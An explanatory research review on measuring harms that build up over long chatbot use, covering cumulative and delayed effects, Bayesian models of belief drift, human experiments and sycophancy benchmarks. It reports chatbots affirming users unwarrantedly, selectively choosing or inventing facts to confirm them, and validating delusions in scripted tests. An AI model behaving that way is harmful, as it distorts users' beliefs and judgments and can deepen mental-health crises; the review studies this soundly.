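# Measuring harms from AI that build up slowly over long use

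## What is a slow harm from AI, and why is it hard to see?

A slow harm from AI is damage to a person's beliefs, abilities, relationships or mental health that comes from using an AI system over weeks, months or years, rather than from any single answer. Most of the concern is about chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

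*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two users who each mention feeling low to a chatbot ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may just be curious or talking a subject through. If they come once a week over ten weeks, they may point to a more serious psychological problem. A reviewer who reads only one of the weekly conversations will see a passing remark. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so a model that uses it to judge elapsed time may respond to both users in the same way.

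The ten weekly remarks in the example are a sign of trouble, but they don't show whether the chatbot made the low mood worse, eased it, or had no effect on it.

### The basic terms

Mitchell and colleagues define a session as an uninterrupted period in which a user talks with a chatbot. A person's interaction history is all of their sessions with AI systems, including the order and timing of those sessions. The user in the weekly case has a history of ten sessions, and the other user has a history of one.

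In epidemiology, an exposure is contact with something that may affect health. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term from research on air pollution, but warn that AI, unlike polluted air, can also benefit people. A description of an exposure has to cover its amount, kind and timing. For example, an hour a day of help with spreadsheets and an hour a day of consolation at midnight are equal in amount but differ in kind and timing. The dose is the amount or strength of the exposure. The outcome is what researchers then measure in the person, such as a loneliness score, a diagnosis or a skill test result.

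Parikh and colleagues describe how researchers could test whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. The researchers would enrol teenagers with no earlier diagnosis, record their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new depressive episodes, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. This is a cohort study, in which researchers follow people with different exposures and compare their outcomes. (In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same survey questions at several dates.) The results would be hard to interpret because of confounders, which affect both exposure and outcome and can make the two look causally linked. Family income, friendships, social media use and earlier mental health could all be confounders. Teenagers who are prone to depression may also seek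 out the chatbot because of how they feel.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning exposures by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the exposure. But such trials usually last only weeks, and participants know someone is logging their conversations. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. They usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average member of one group scores higher than about 58% of the other group.

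Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when this is not warranted. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic if it affirms the user at the expense of independent judgment or a correction the user needed, even if the reply contains no factual error. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count on their own. Belief drift is a gradual change in what a person believes, or how firmly, without matching evidence. This excludes learning, such as when someone changes their mind because a chatbot showed them good data.

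Dependence means a continued or growing need for the system that is hard to give up and costs the person something. The evidence gives reason to keep this definition strict. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but found that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

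### Growth, delay and repeated chance

If more people are worse off after a year of use than after a week, at least three processes could explain this, and each needs a different kind of study.

One is a cumulative effect, in which each exposure adds to what the earlier ones left behind. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, state the condition for this in their analysis of chat logs from 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots: the influence of one message has to last longer than the gap before the next. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Let each session add one unit of influence, and let a share *r* of the total survive until the next session. After *n* sessions the total is

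1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*),

which levels off at 1 / (1 − *r*). If nine tenths survives each gap, influence climbs towards ten times that of a single session. If only one tenth survives, it never passes 1.12 times, and the hundredth session leaves the person about where the first did. Spacing therefore cuts both ways. Ten low moods spread over ten weeks are more worrying as a symptom than ten in an hour, but ten doses of flattery spread over ten weeks may have less effect than ten in an hour, because each has time to wear off.

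To show that an effect is cumulative, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly and find that the gap between exposed and unexposed groups widens. A difference at week four is not enough, because it may have been just as large after the first session.

A delayed effect is one that appears some time after the exposure, whether or not the exposure continues. The delay is called the latency (engineers use the same word for a computer's response time, which is unrelated). *Planning and Conducting Clinical Research* divides it, as medical researchers often do, into an induction time, from sufficient exposure to the start of the disease, and a latent period, in which the disease exists but does not show. Something similar could happen with a belief, which might become fixed months before anyone loses a friend over it.

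Latencies can be very long. *In search of induction and latency periods* quotes a study of uranium miners whose relative risk of lung cancer rose for about 8.5 years after exposure and returned to the background level only after about 34. A study that followed those miners for a single year would have missed most of the harm. The European Food Safety Authority's pesticide panel says in its *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* that the expected latency determines how long a study must run. That can mean more than ten years for cancer, with several measurements of exposure, and days or weeks for a disturbance of the immune system. Nobody knows the latency of harms from chatbots. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so even its earliest users have used it for only about four years.

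The remaining possibility involves no build-up inside the person at all. Each exposure may carry the same small chance of harm, so that the thousandth session is exactly as dangerous as the first, and people with long histories come to harm more often only because they have had more chances. If each of *N* independent exposures carries a chance *x*, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − *x*)ᴺ.

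Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections. *Modeling the relative risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection to inform risk-cost-benefit analyses* gives the risk of an activity made up of many short segments. While the total stays small, adding up the separate risks gives approximately the right answer. According to research reviewed in *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on risk communication, people tend to underestimate such totals.

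The same average rate of harm per conversation can come from very different patterns across users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In 0.048% of them, about one in 2,100, there were signs that the user had taken on a distorted view of reality. If every conversation carried that chance for every user, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 41% chance of at least one such episode within a year. But the rate would also be 0.048% if one user in a thousand showed these signs in about half of their conversations and nobody else ever did. The study cannot distinguish these cases because it examined conversations one at a time and could not follow users from one to the next. It would help to compare the risk per session for new and long-standing users in a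 very large sample. A similar risk in both groups would be evidence against build-up, while a higher risk among long-standing users would be a reason to look for it.

### What changes: the model, the person or the exchange

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue for separating three things that can change over time: system behaviour, patterns of interaction and outcomes for users. A chatbot repeatedly endorsing the user's view is an example of system behaviour. Asking it for advice more often is a change in the interaction, and getting less satisfaction from human company is an outcome. Evidence of a change in one of these does not show that the others have changed.

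Testers can study the model's behaviour without any human present, by having another language model play the user, though simulated distress cannot establish that a real person would suffer. The person can change while the model stays the same, and in ways that no transcript records. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely than users who gave them up for a day, although most of them had used the assistants chiefly for productivity. (That is an effect of stopping. It does not show that loneliness had been building up beforehand.)

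Conversations can also escalate. Sharma and colleagues found groups of conversations with a potential for distorted beliefs, and in most of these groups that potential grew as the conversation went on. Users looked for validation, the model gave it, and users then made further claims based on it. Someone who read only one side of such a conversation would miss how each turn led to the next.

### Four kinds of long-term effect

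Mitchell and colleagues sort the possible effects on people into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Why a single session does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective (feelings and relationships) | A user relies on the chatbot for comfort and neglects other people | Social habits shift only under sustained use |
| Cognitive (thinking and skill) | A user hands over reasoning and memory work and loses the skill | The skill fades through lack of practice |
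| Epistemic (belief and knowledge) | A user's political or moral views gradually move | Each shift is tiny, and the pressure is spread over many sessions |
| Clinical (mental health) | Use becomes compulsive and hard to regulate | The rate and degree of use escalate over time |

The scheme is useful as a list of places to look, but less useful as a guide to timing. It defines a longitudinal impact as one that either grows or first appears as the period of use lengthens, so it groups cumulative effects with delayed ones. Some entries also rest on research that isn't about chatbots. The support cited for attachment includes a 1956 paper on mass media, and the support for loss of skill includes a 2008 study of satellite navigation. These are reasonable analogies, but they can't be used to estimate the size of a chatbot's effect.

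Cognitive harm can come from the same act that brings a benefit. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, notes that handing mental work to a machine can free up cognitive resources and improve efficiency, but that research also suggests it may affect how well people maintain their cognitive skills over the long term.

### The argument that safety work neglects slow harm

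In an example they say is invented, Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps validating the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts, and makes the alternatives harder to consider. Li and colleagues use the example to introduce "trajectory neglect", their term for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents.

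They give three reasons why this happens, the first of which is salience. Anyone can copy and share a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of willingness to hear other views leaves nothing comparable to inspect. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Affective AI Safety* that emotional harms can occur without any single output being wrong, and that the people affected may not notice because their altered responses feel like their own. The Claude conversations provide some evidence for this. Most users who had taken on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief and no regret, and in a separate sample of user ratings, conversations of this type received more approval than average. User complaints and ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

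It is also hard to tell whether an assistant caused a harm. If a user becomes more isolated while using one, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Finally, slow harms are harder to measure than a model's outputs, which can be tested against a clear target and given a repeatable score. Researchers who study people must decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average over everyone can hide a subgroup that came to harm. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI use to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. Another problem they raise is that developers keep updating the chatbot between measurements.

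The thesis is hard to judge as a claim about attention, because Li and colleagues don't count how much safety work goes where. Lawmakers, at least, have noticed chatbots. American legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. The thesis is more convincing as a claim about inference. Even if slow harms turn out to be rare, finding no unacceptable answer in a sample of outputs does not establish that a system is safe for sustained use. It would be equally wrong to treat a lack of visible harm as a sign of hidden harm.

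Li and colleagues caution that a change in a user is not in itself a harm, because people often ask for advice to change what they think or do. Repetition can strengthen learning, a later reply can correct an earlier mistake, and studies of AI companions have found that loneliness eases for a while after use. Even a lost skill may not matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS.

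Researchers have to name the adverse outcome, and say why it is adverse, before they can call a change a harm. For the user with the ten weekly remarks, the outcome could be worsening depression, measured in the first week and again in the tenth. Researchers would compare the change in scores among chatbot users with the change among similar people randomly assigned not to use the chatbot. If both groups worsened equally, the user would have been telling the chatbot about a decline it had not caused.

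## How can agreeable answers shift a person's beliefs?

A chatbot's agreement can change what someone believes even if the chatbot says nothing false and the person reasons carefully. This can happen whenever the person takes the agreement as evidence but the chatbot would have agreed anyway.

In an invented example, someone suspects that a colleague is taking credit for their work and puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. They describe ten incidents to a chatbot, and each time it agrees that the colleague is probably to blame. The person assumes that the chatbot would agree 60% of the time if the suspicion were true and 40% if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, they multiply the odds by this ratio after each reply. After ten replies the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

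This chatbot, however, agrees with everybody. It would have agreed just as often if the colleague were innocent, so the correct ratio is 1 and the person should still be at 50%. If they partly allow for the flattery and use a ratio of 1.2, ten replies still take them to odds of about 6 to 1, or 86%. Partly allowing for it only slows the climb, so they pass 99% after 26 replies instead of 12.

The example also assumes that the person forgets nothing between replies and treats each one as a separate piece of evidence, though real people may do neither.

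### Two models of a rational user

Two papers from February 2026 model this mechanism formally. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a bias in how a chatbot selects examples. In their model, a user who has seen some initial data holds several hypotheses with different probabilities. The user picks one, with a chance equal to its current probability, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore this choice and draw its next example from the world as it is, and over many rounds the user would settle on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example that would be typical if the chosen hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the example had come from the world.

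Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief then stays where it was:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀),

where the average runs over the hypotheses that users might state and the examples they might get back. The reason is that users expect to see examples in the proportions that their own beliefs predict, and a chatbot that tailors examples to stated beliefs produces exactly those proportions. Individuals do move, because each run of fitting examples makes the stated hypothesis look better. Take an invented group of 100 users who all give one theory a 70% chance and its rival 30%. After enough rounds about 70 of them will be sure of the first theory and about 30 sure of the second. A survey that tracked only the group's average belief would find no change.

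The proof holds even if the user is free of wishful thinking and confirmation bias, but it assumes the user doesn't know what the chatbot is doing. Someone who knew that every example depended only on their own stated guess would have no reason to change their beliefs.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a longer exchange about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

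1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

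A single fact in this model has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the colleague example. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached one half when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic carry no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

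To separate the effect of flattery from that of error, they also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π. A sycophantic reply changes the opinion that the user states next, and the chatbot then supports that new opinion, whereas the random errors did not build on each other. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts lowered the rate of false certainty but did not eliminate the effect, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention.

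Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers in the simulation for plausibility, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real users will end up this way. The simulated user also cannot consult friends or newspapers, and she keeps her belief in full from one round to the next. The build-up over 100 rounds follows from these assumptions, so it is not evidence that beliefs build up in people.

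### Does it help to know that the chatbot flatters?

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a chatbot picks sycophantic replies but not how often it does so (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation. She was much less prone to false certainty than the naive user, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery became obvious and the rate of false certainty fell.

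The informed user found a chatbot restricted to true facts harder to see through, and it misled her more often than the chatbot that made things up. It raised the rate of false certainty at every level of π from 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing facts.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers a more reassuring theory, in which a user who correctly anticipates how far the chatbot slants its advice can adjust for the slant and keep the information. More flattery then makes no difference on average, unless it exceeds what the user expected. The two accounts are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann describe average behaviour among users who already know the degree of flattery, while Chandra and colleagues count the rare failures among users who have to work it out. In Chandra and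 colleagues' simulation, informed users also moved towards the truth on average when the chatbot was informative often enough.

A warning may not be enough to turn a naive user into an informed one. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Throughout the chat, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot's integrity less than people who saw no banner (*d* = −0.18), but were almost as convinced that they had been in the right (*d* = −0.08, not statistically significant). A second banner, which added that this validation harms relationships and well-being, did no better. The margins of error allow for a reduction in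 conviction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the labels may have given a little protection that the experiment could not confirm.

People may learn more from experience than from a banner. In an experiment accompanying their theory, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot's advice brought the choices of people with opposite initial leanings closer together, and more so among those who used AI at least weekly. But frequent users may differ from occasional ones in other ways.

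### What experiments on people have found

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of a classic puzzle. They told 557 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, but not that the rule was "all three numbers are even". Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot. Many sequences that fit a narrow guess such as "increases by two", like 8, 10, 12, also fit the true rule, so a chatbot can keep confirming the wrong guess indefinitely without breaking the rule.

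The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised participants but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. The difference between the ordinary chatbot group and the random-number group is large and clear. The difference in discovery rates between the groups that received confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Dropout also differed, with 16.1% of the random-number group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that received confirming sequences.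 The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, so the experiment recorded belief change within one short session, on a puzzle with no personal stake for participants.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Readers of an online forum had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot over eight turns.

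On a seven-point scale, people who received affirmation rated themselves more in the right than those who received criticism, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When they wrote to the other person, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who received criticism. Yet they trusted the chatbot more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was about 13% higher. They stated this intention after only one exchange, so it does not show dependence.

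Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences they found between groups could therefore come from flattery, criticism, or both.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 Americans held short conversations with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after talking to a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or one that chatted about a neutral topic, cats and dogs. Attitudes became more extreme and more certain after validation, and less so after questioning.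 Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models, which were not instructed to flatter, had no such effect in these experiments.

The third of these experiments separated the effects of a chatbot's facts from those of its validation. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the models, in which selected evidence changes beliefs and compliments play no part. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. A chatbot that stopped giving compliments but kept picking convenient facts might therefore seem less sycophantic and still have much the same influence.

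Conlon and Schwardmann provide the main evidence on the other side. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and estimating taxes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12. A version prompted to be more flattering lost most of this benefit but did not drive people further apart than deciding alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

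The result probably holds for other models. Conlon and Schwardmann put the same opening messages to 102 others, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them favoured the user's side, and this tendency had not changed significantly since 2024. The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of models. Few people have much of their identity invested in a tax estimate, and Conlon and Schwardmann say flattery may do more harm in politics and personal conflict.

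A shift in belief can accumulate only if it outlasts the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with a chatbot that tried to persuade people rather than agree with them. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the acts with the chatbot for five minutes each. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

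Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts again. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it had argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 of these people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, because the ratings had moved further from their starting point. But the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either case, so the data support a lasting effect but do not establish that it grew.

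Even the persistence of the effect is less certain than it looks. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this and found no such movement during the five-minute conversations. Over the following two weeks, however, high ratings of acts that people had not discussed fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts held steady. Some of the difference between the first and last ratings could therefore have appeared without persuasion.

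None of these experiments measured drift over repeated use.

| Study | Contact with the chatbot | When researchers measured beliefs | What the timing can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Three rounds in about five minutes | In every round | Change within one session |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply, or one eight-turn chat | Afterwards only | A difference after one exchange |
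| Rathje and colleagues | One short conversation | Before and after | Change across one session |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Six or seven short chats in one sitting | Before and after each chat | Whether the effect changes from task to task |
| Teng and colleagues | Four persuasive chats in one visit | Before, after and two weeks later | Persistence without further contact |

Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in the chatbot's effect over the ten tasks. This is weak evidence against build-up, because each task raised a new question and the chatbot never addressed the same belief twice. Cheng and colleagues, and Rathje and colleagues, infer a long-term risk from an effect measured after one conversation. That effect might grow with repetition, stay the same size, or shrink as people get used to the flattery. Single-session results cannot replace longer records, which include a three-week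 trial of sycophantic chatbots and the chat logs of people with delusions.

### Why confidence and accuracy need separate measures

An ordinary chatbot made people more confident both in the number puzzle and in the decision tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann studied. Only 5.9% of the people who used it in the puzzle found the rule, while in the decision tasks people's errors became smaller. Measuring confidence alone would not have shown this difference, so a researcher could not have used it to tell harm from benefit. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between confidence and competence when people reason about moral questions with AI.

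Lower confidence can be an improvement. Among people who saw random sequences in the puzzle, confidence fell by more than half the scale, and about 70% of them still had the wrong rule, so most had good reason to doubt themselves. Accuracy alone is also an incomplete measure, because a person can keep the same wrong answer while becoming far less willing to reconsider it.

It helps to compare how sure people are with how often they are right. Suppose 1,000 people had the invented conversation about the colleague, and half of their suspicions were true. All of them would end up 98% sure, but 500 would be wrong. They would be right just as often as at the start, when they were 50% sure and their confidence matched their accuracy.

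### How to tell drift from learning

Researchers can separate the two only if they know how much evidence the replies contained. One way to find out is to ask the chatbot the same question from both sides. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 60 standard messages, two for each task. In its first reply, the chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration supported the message's leaning.

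For questions with known answers, the same method yields a likelihood ratio. Suppose, in another invented case, that a chatbot agrees with 95% of the true claims users put to it and 90% of the false ones. Its agreement is then weak evidence that a claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Ten independent agreements would justify raising a user's confidence from 50% to 63%. If the user's confidence has risen to 98%, 13 points of the increase are learning and the other 35 are drift.

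Moral and political questions have no agreed set of correct answers to check beliefs against. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) write in *BASIL* that, in research on language models, methods that depend on an objective truth are of limited use for subjective or uncertain questions. The same problem arises with people, but researchers can still compare users of an agreeable chatbot with people who receive evidence chosen without regard to their views, as Batista and Griffiths did with random sequences. If the first group becomes much more certain than the second, the selection of evidence is the likely cause.

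Researchers can also check whether people who began on opposite sides move together or apart. Giving everyone the same facts will often bring them closer, while tailoring the facts to each person will tend to separate them. But convergence alone does not prove learning. The persuading chatbot in Hong Kong drew strict and lenient judgments towards the middle of the scale because it was instructed to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer are better evidence of learning than the convergence.

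## What do present tests of AI models catch, and what do they miss?

Testers don't need human users to measure how readily a chatbot agrees with people. Many tests send a model one message and score its reply. Others add some history before the message, such as a scripted conversation or a record of someone's real chats, or have a second model play the user over a long exchange.

### One message, one reply

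Flattery in personal advice is hard to score because there is rarely a correct answer. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test by Cheng and colleagues, therefore compares models' answers with votes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members judge whether they were in the wrong. It measures social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's "face", or desired self-image, more than is warranted. When the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, eight models still sided with the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%.

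Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied a later version that scores four behaviours. For three of them, they used 1,000 posts from people the forum had blamed. A judge model, a language model that grades replies against written criteria, decided whether each reply validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's account of the situation. The fourth behaviour, moral sycophancy, is scored without a judge model. The tester describes the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and counts the pair as sycophantic if the model tells both people they did nothing wrong. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Moral sycophancy is the clearest sign of a problem among the four, since validation or a soft tone can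 be appropriate.

Researchers usually test models through an API, which is meant for programmers, while the public uses a website or app. According to a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Klem and Peters compared APIs with websites using 57,000 replies from four models. Replies on the websites were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high. But DeepSeek's moral sycophancy was lower on the website (43%) than through the API (82.3%). API tests can therefore overstate or understate sycophancy in the product people use.

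Rankings also depend on the measure. SycEval, which tests explicit agreement with users' factual claims, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least. Klem and Peters opened a new conversation for every message, so their results don't show how a model behaves towards someone it has been talking to for a month.

### Scripted conversations

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted 12-turn scenarios in which a user's delusion deepens. They scored each reply on how far it confirmed the delusion, how far it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user to help. One model refused to be a user's soulmate, kept offering contacts for professional help, and by the twelfth turn was telling the user to call emergency services immediately. But every model did badly when a user asked for help founding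 what amounted to a cult, presented as a commune or retreat.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 scripted messages, one a day, written as if from an isolated, sleep-deprived man whose suspicions about technology turn into psychotic ideas. Four psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale, from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of what was happening.

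Claude Haiku 4.5 introduced a clinical explanation on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so on days 5 and 6. Six other models first did so between days 21 and 26. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 never did. A model could give a clinical explanation without acting on it. GPT-5.1 Instant gave one consistently by day 21 but never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot.

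Responding earlier is not always better, and Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's response premature medicalisation because the first messages described only mild oddities. Each model was tested in only one conversation, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. A more basic limit is that the script is fixed, so the man gets worse whatever the model tells him. The ratings therefore measure how quickly a model responds to someone who is deteriorating, not whether it contributed to the deterioration.

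### Loading a history

A chatbot's hundredth reply can differ from its first even if the developer has not retrained it. Before each reply, the model processes the text in its context window, which holds the conversation so far. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a long conversation. Some models can now take in over a million tokens (words or parts of words), and several products carry personal details from one conversation to the next.

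A model's stated views can change as text accumulates in its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side, but to 10.8% after doing its own research. In a summary for AIhub, *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng adds that the shifts followed the direction of the text, which random variation would not explain.

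Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, their stated positions shifted in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. This is evidence of build-up, but in the model rather than the user, and over only ten rounds. A tester who asked only for opinions would have missed the later changes in the models' actions.

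*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State, used real people's conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, each sending an average of 90 queries in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

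Each model answered with no history, with unrelated synthetic chats of similar length, with a student's own chats, and with a stored profile of the student. The researchers had a model condense the student's chats into the profile, much as commercial memory features do. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without history and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of history.

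| Model | No history | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No increase reported | No significant change | No significant change |

Stored profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the effect. Unrelated chats also had an effect, which is stranger because they contained nothing about the student. Jain suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

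The content of the chats did matter for political explanations, which the students rated as closer to their own views only when the model had correctly inferred those views from the chats.

Jain and colleagues compared models that had some chat history with models that had none. They did not test whether the models were more agreeable after 14 days of chats than after two, so the study does not show that sycophancy grows with use.

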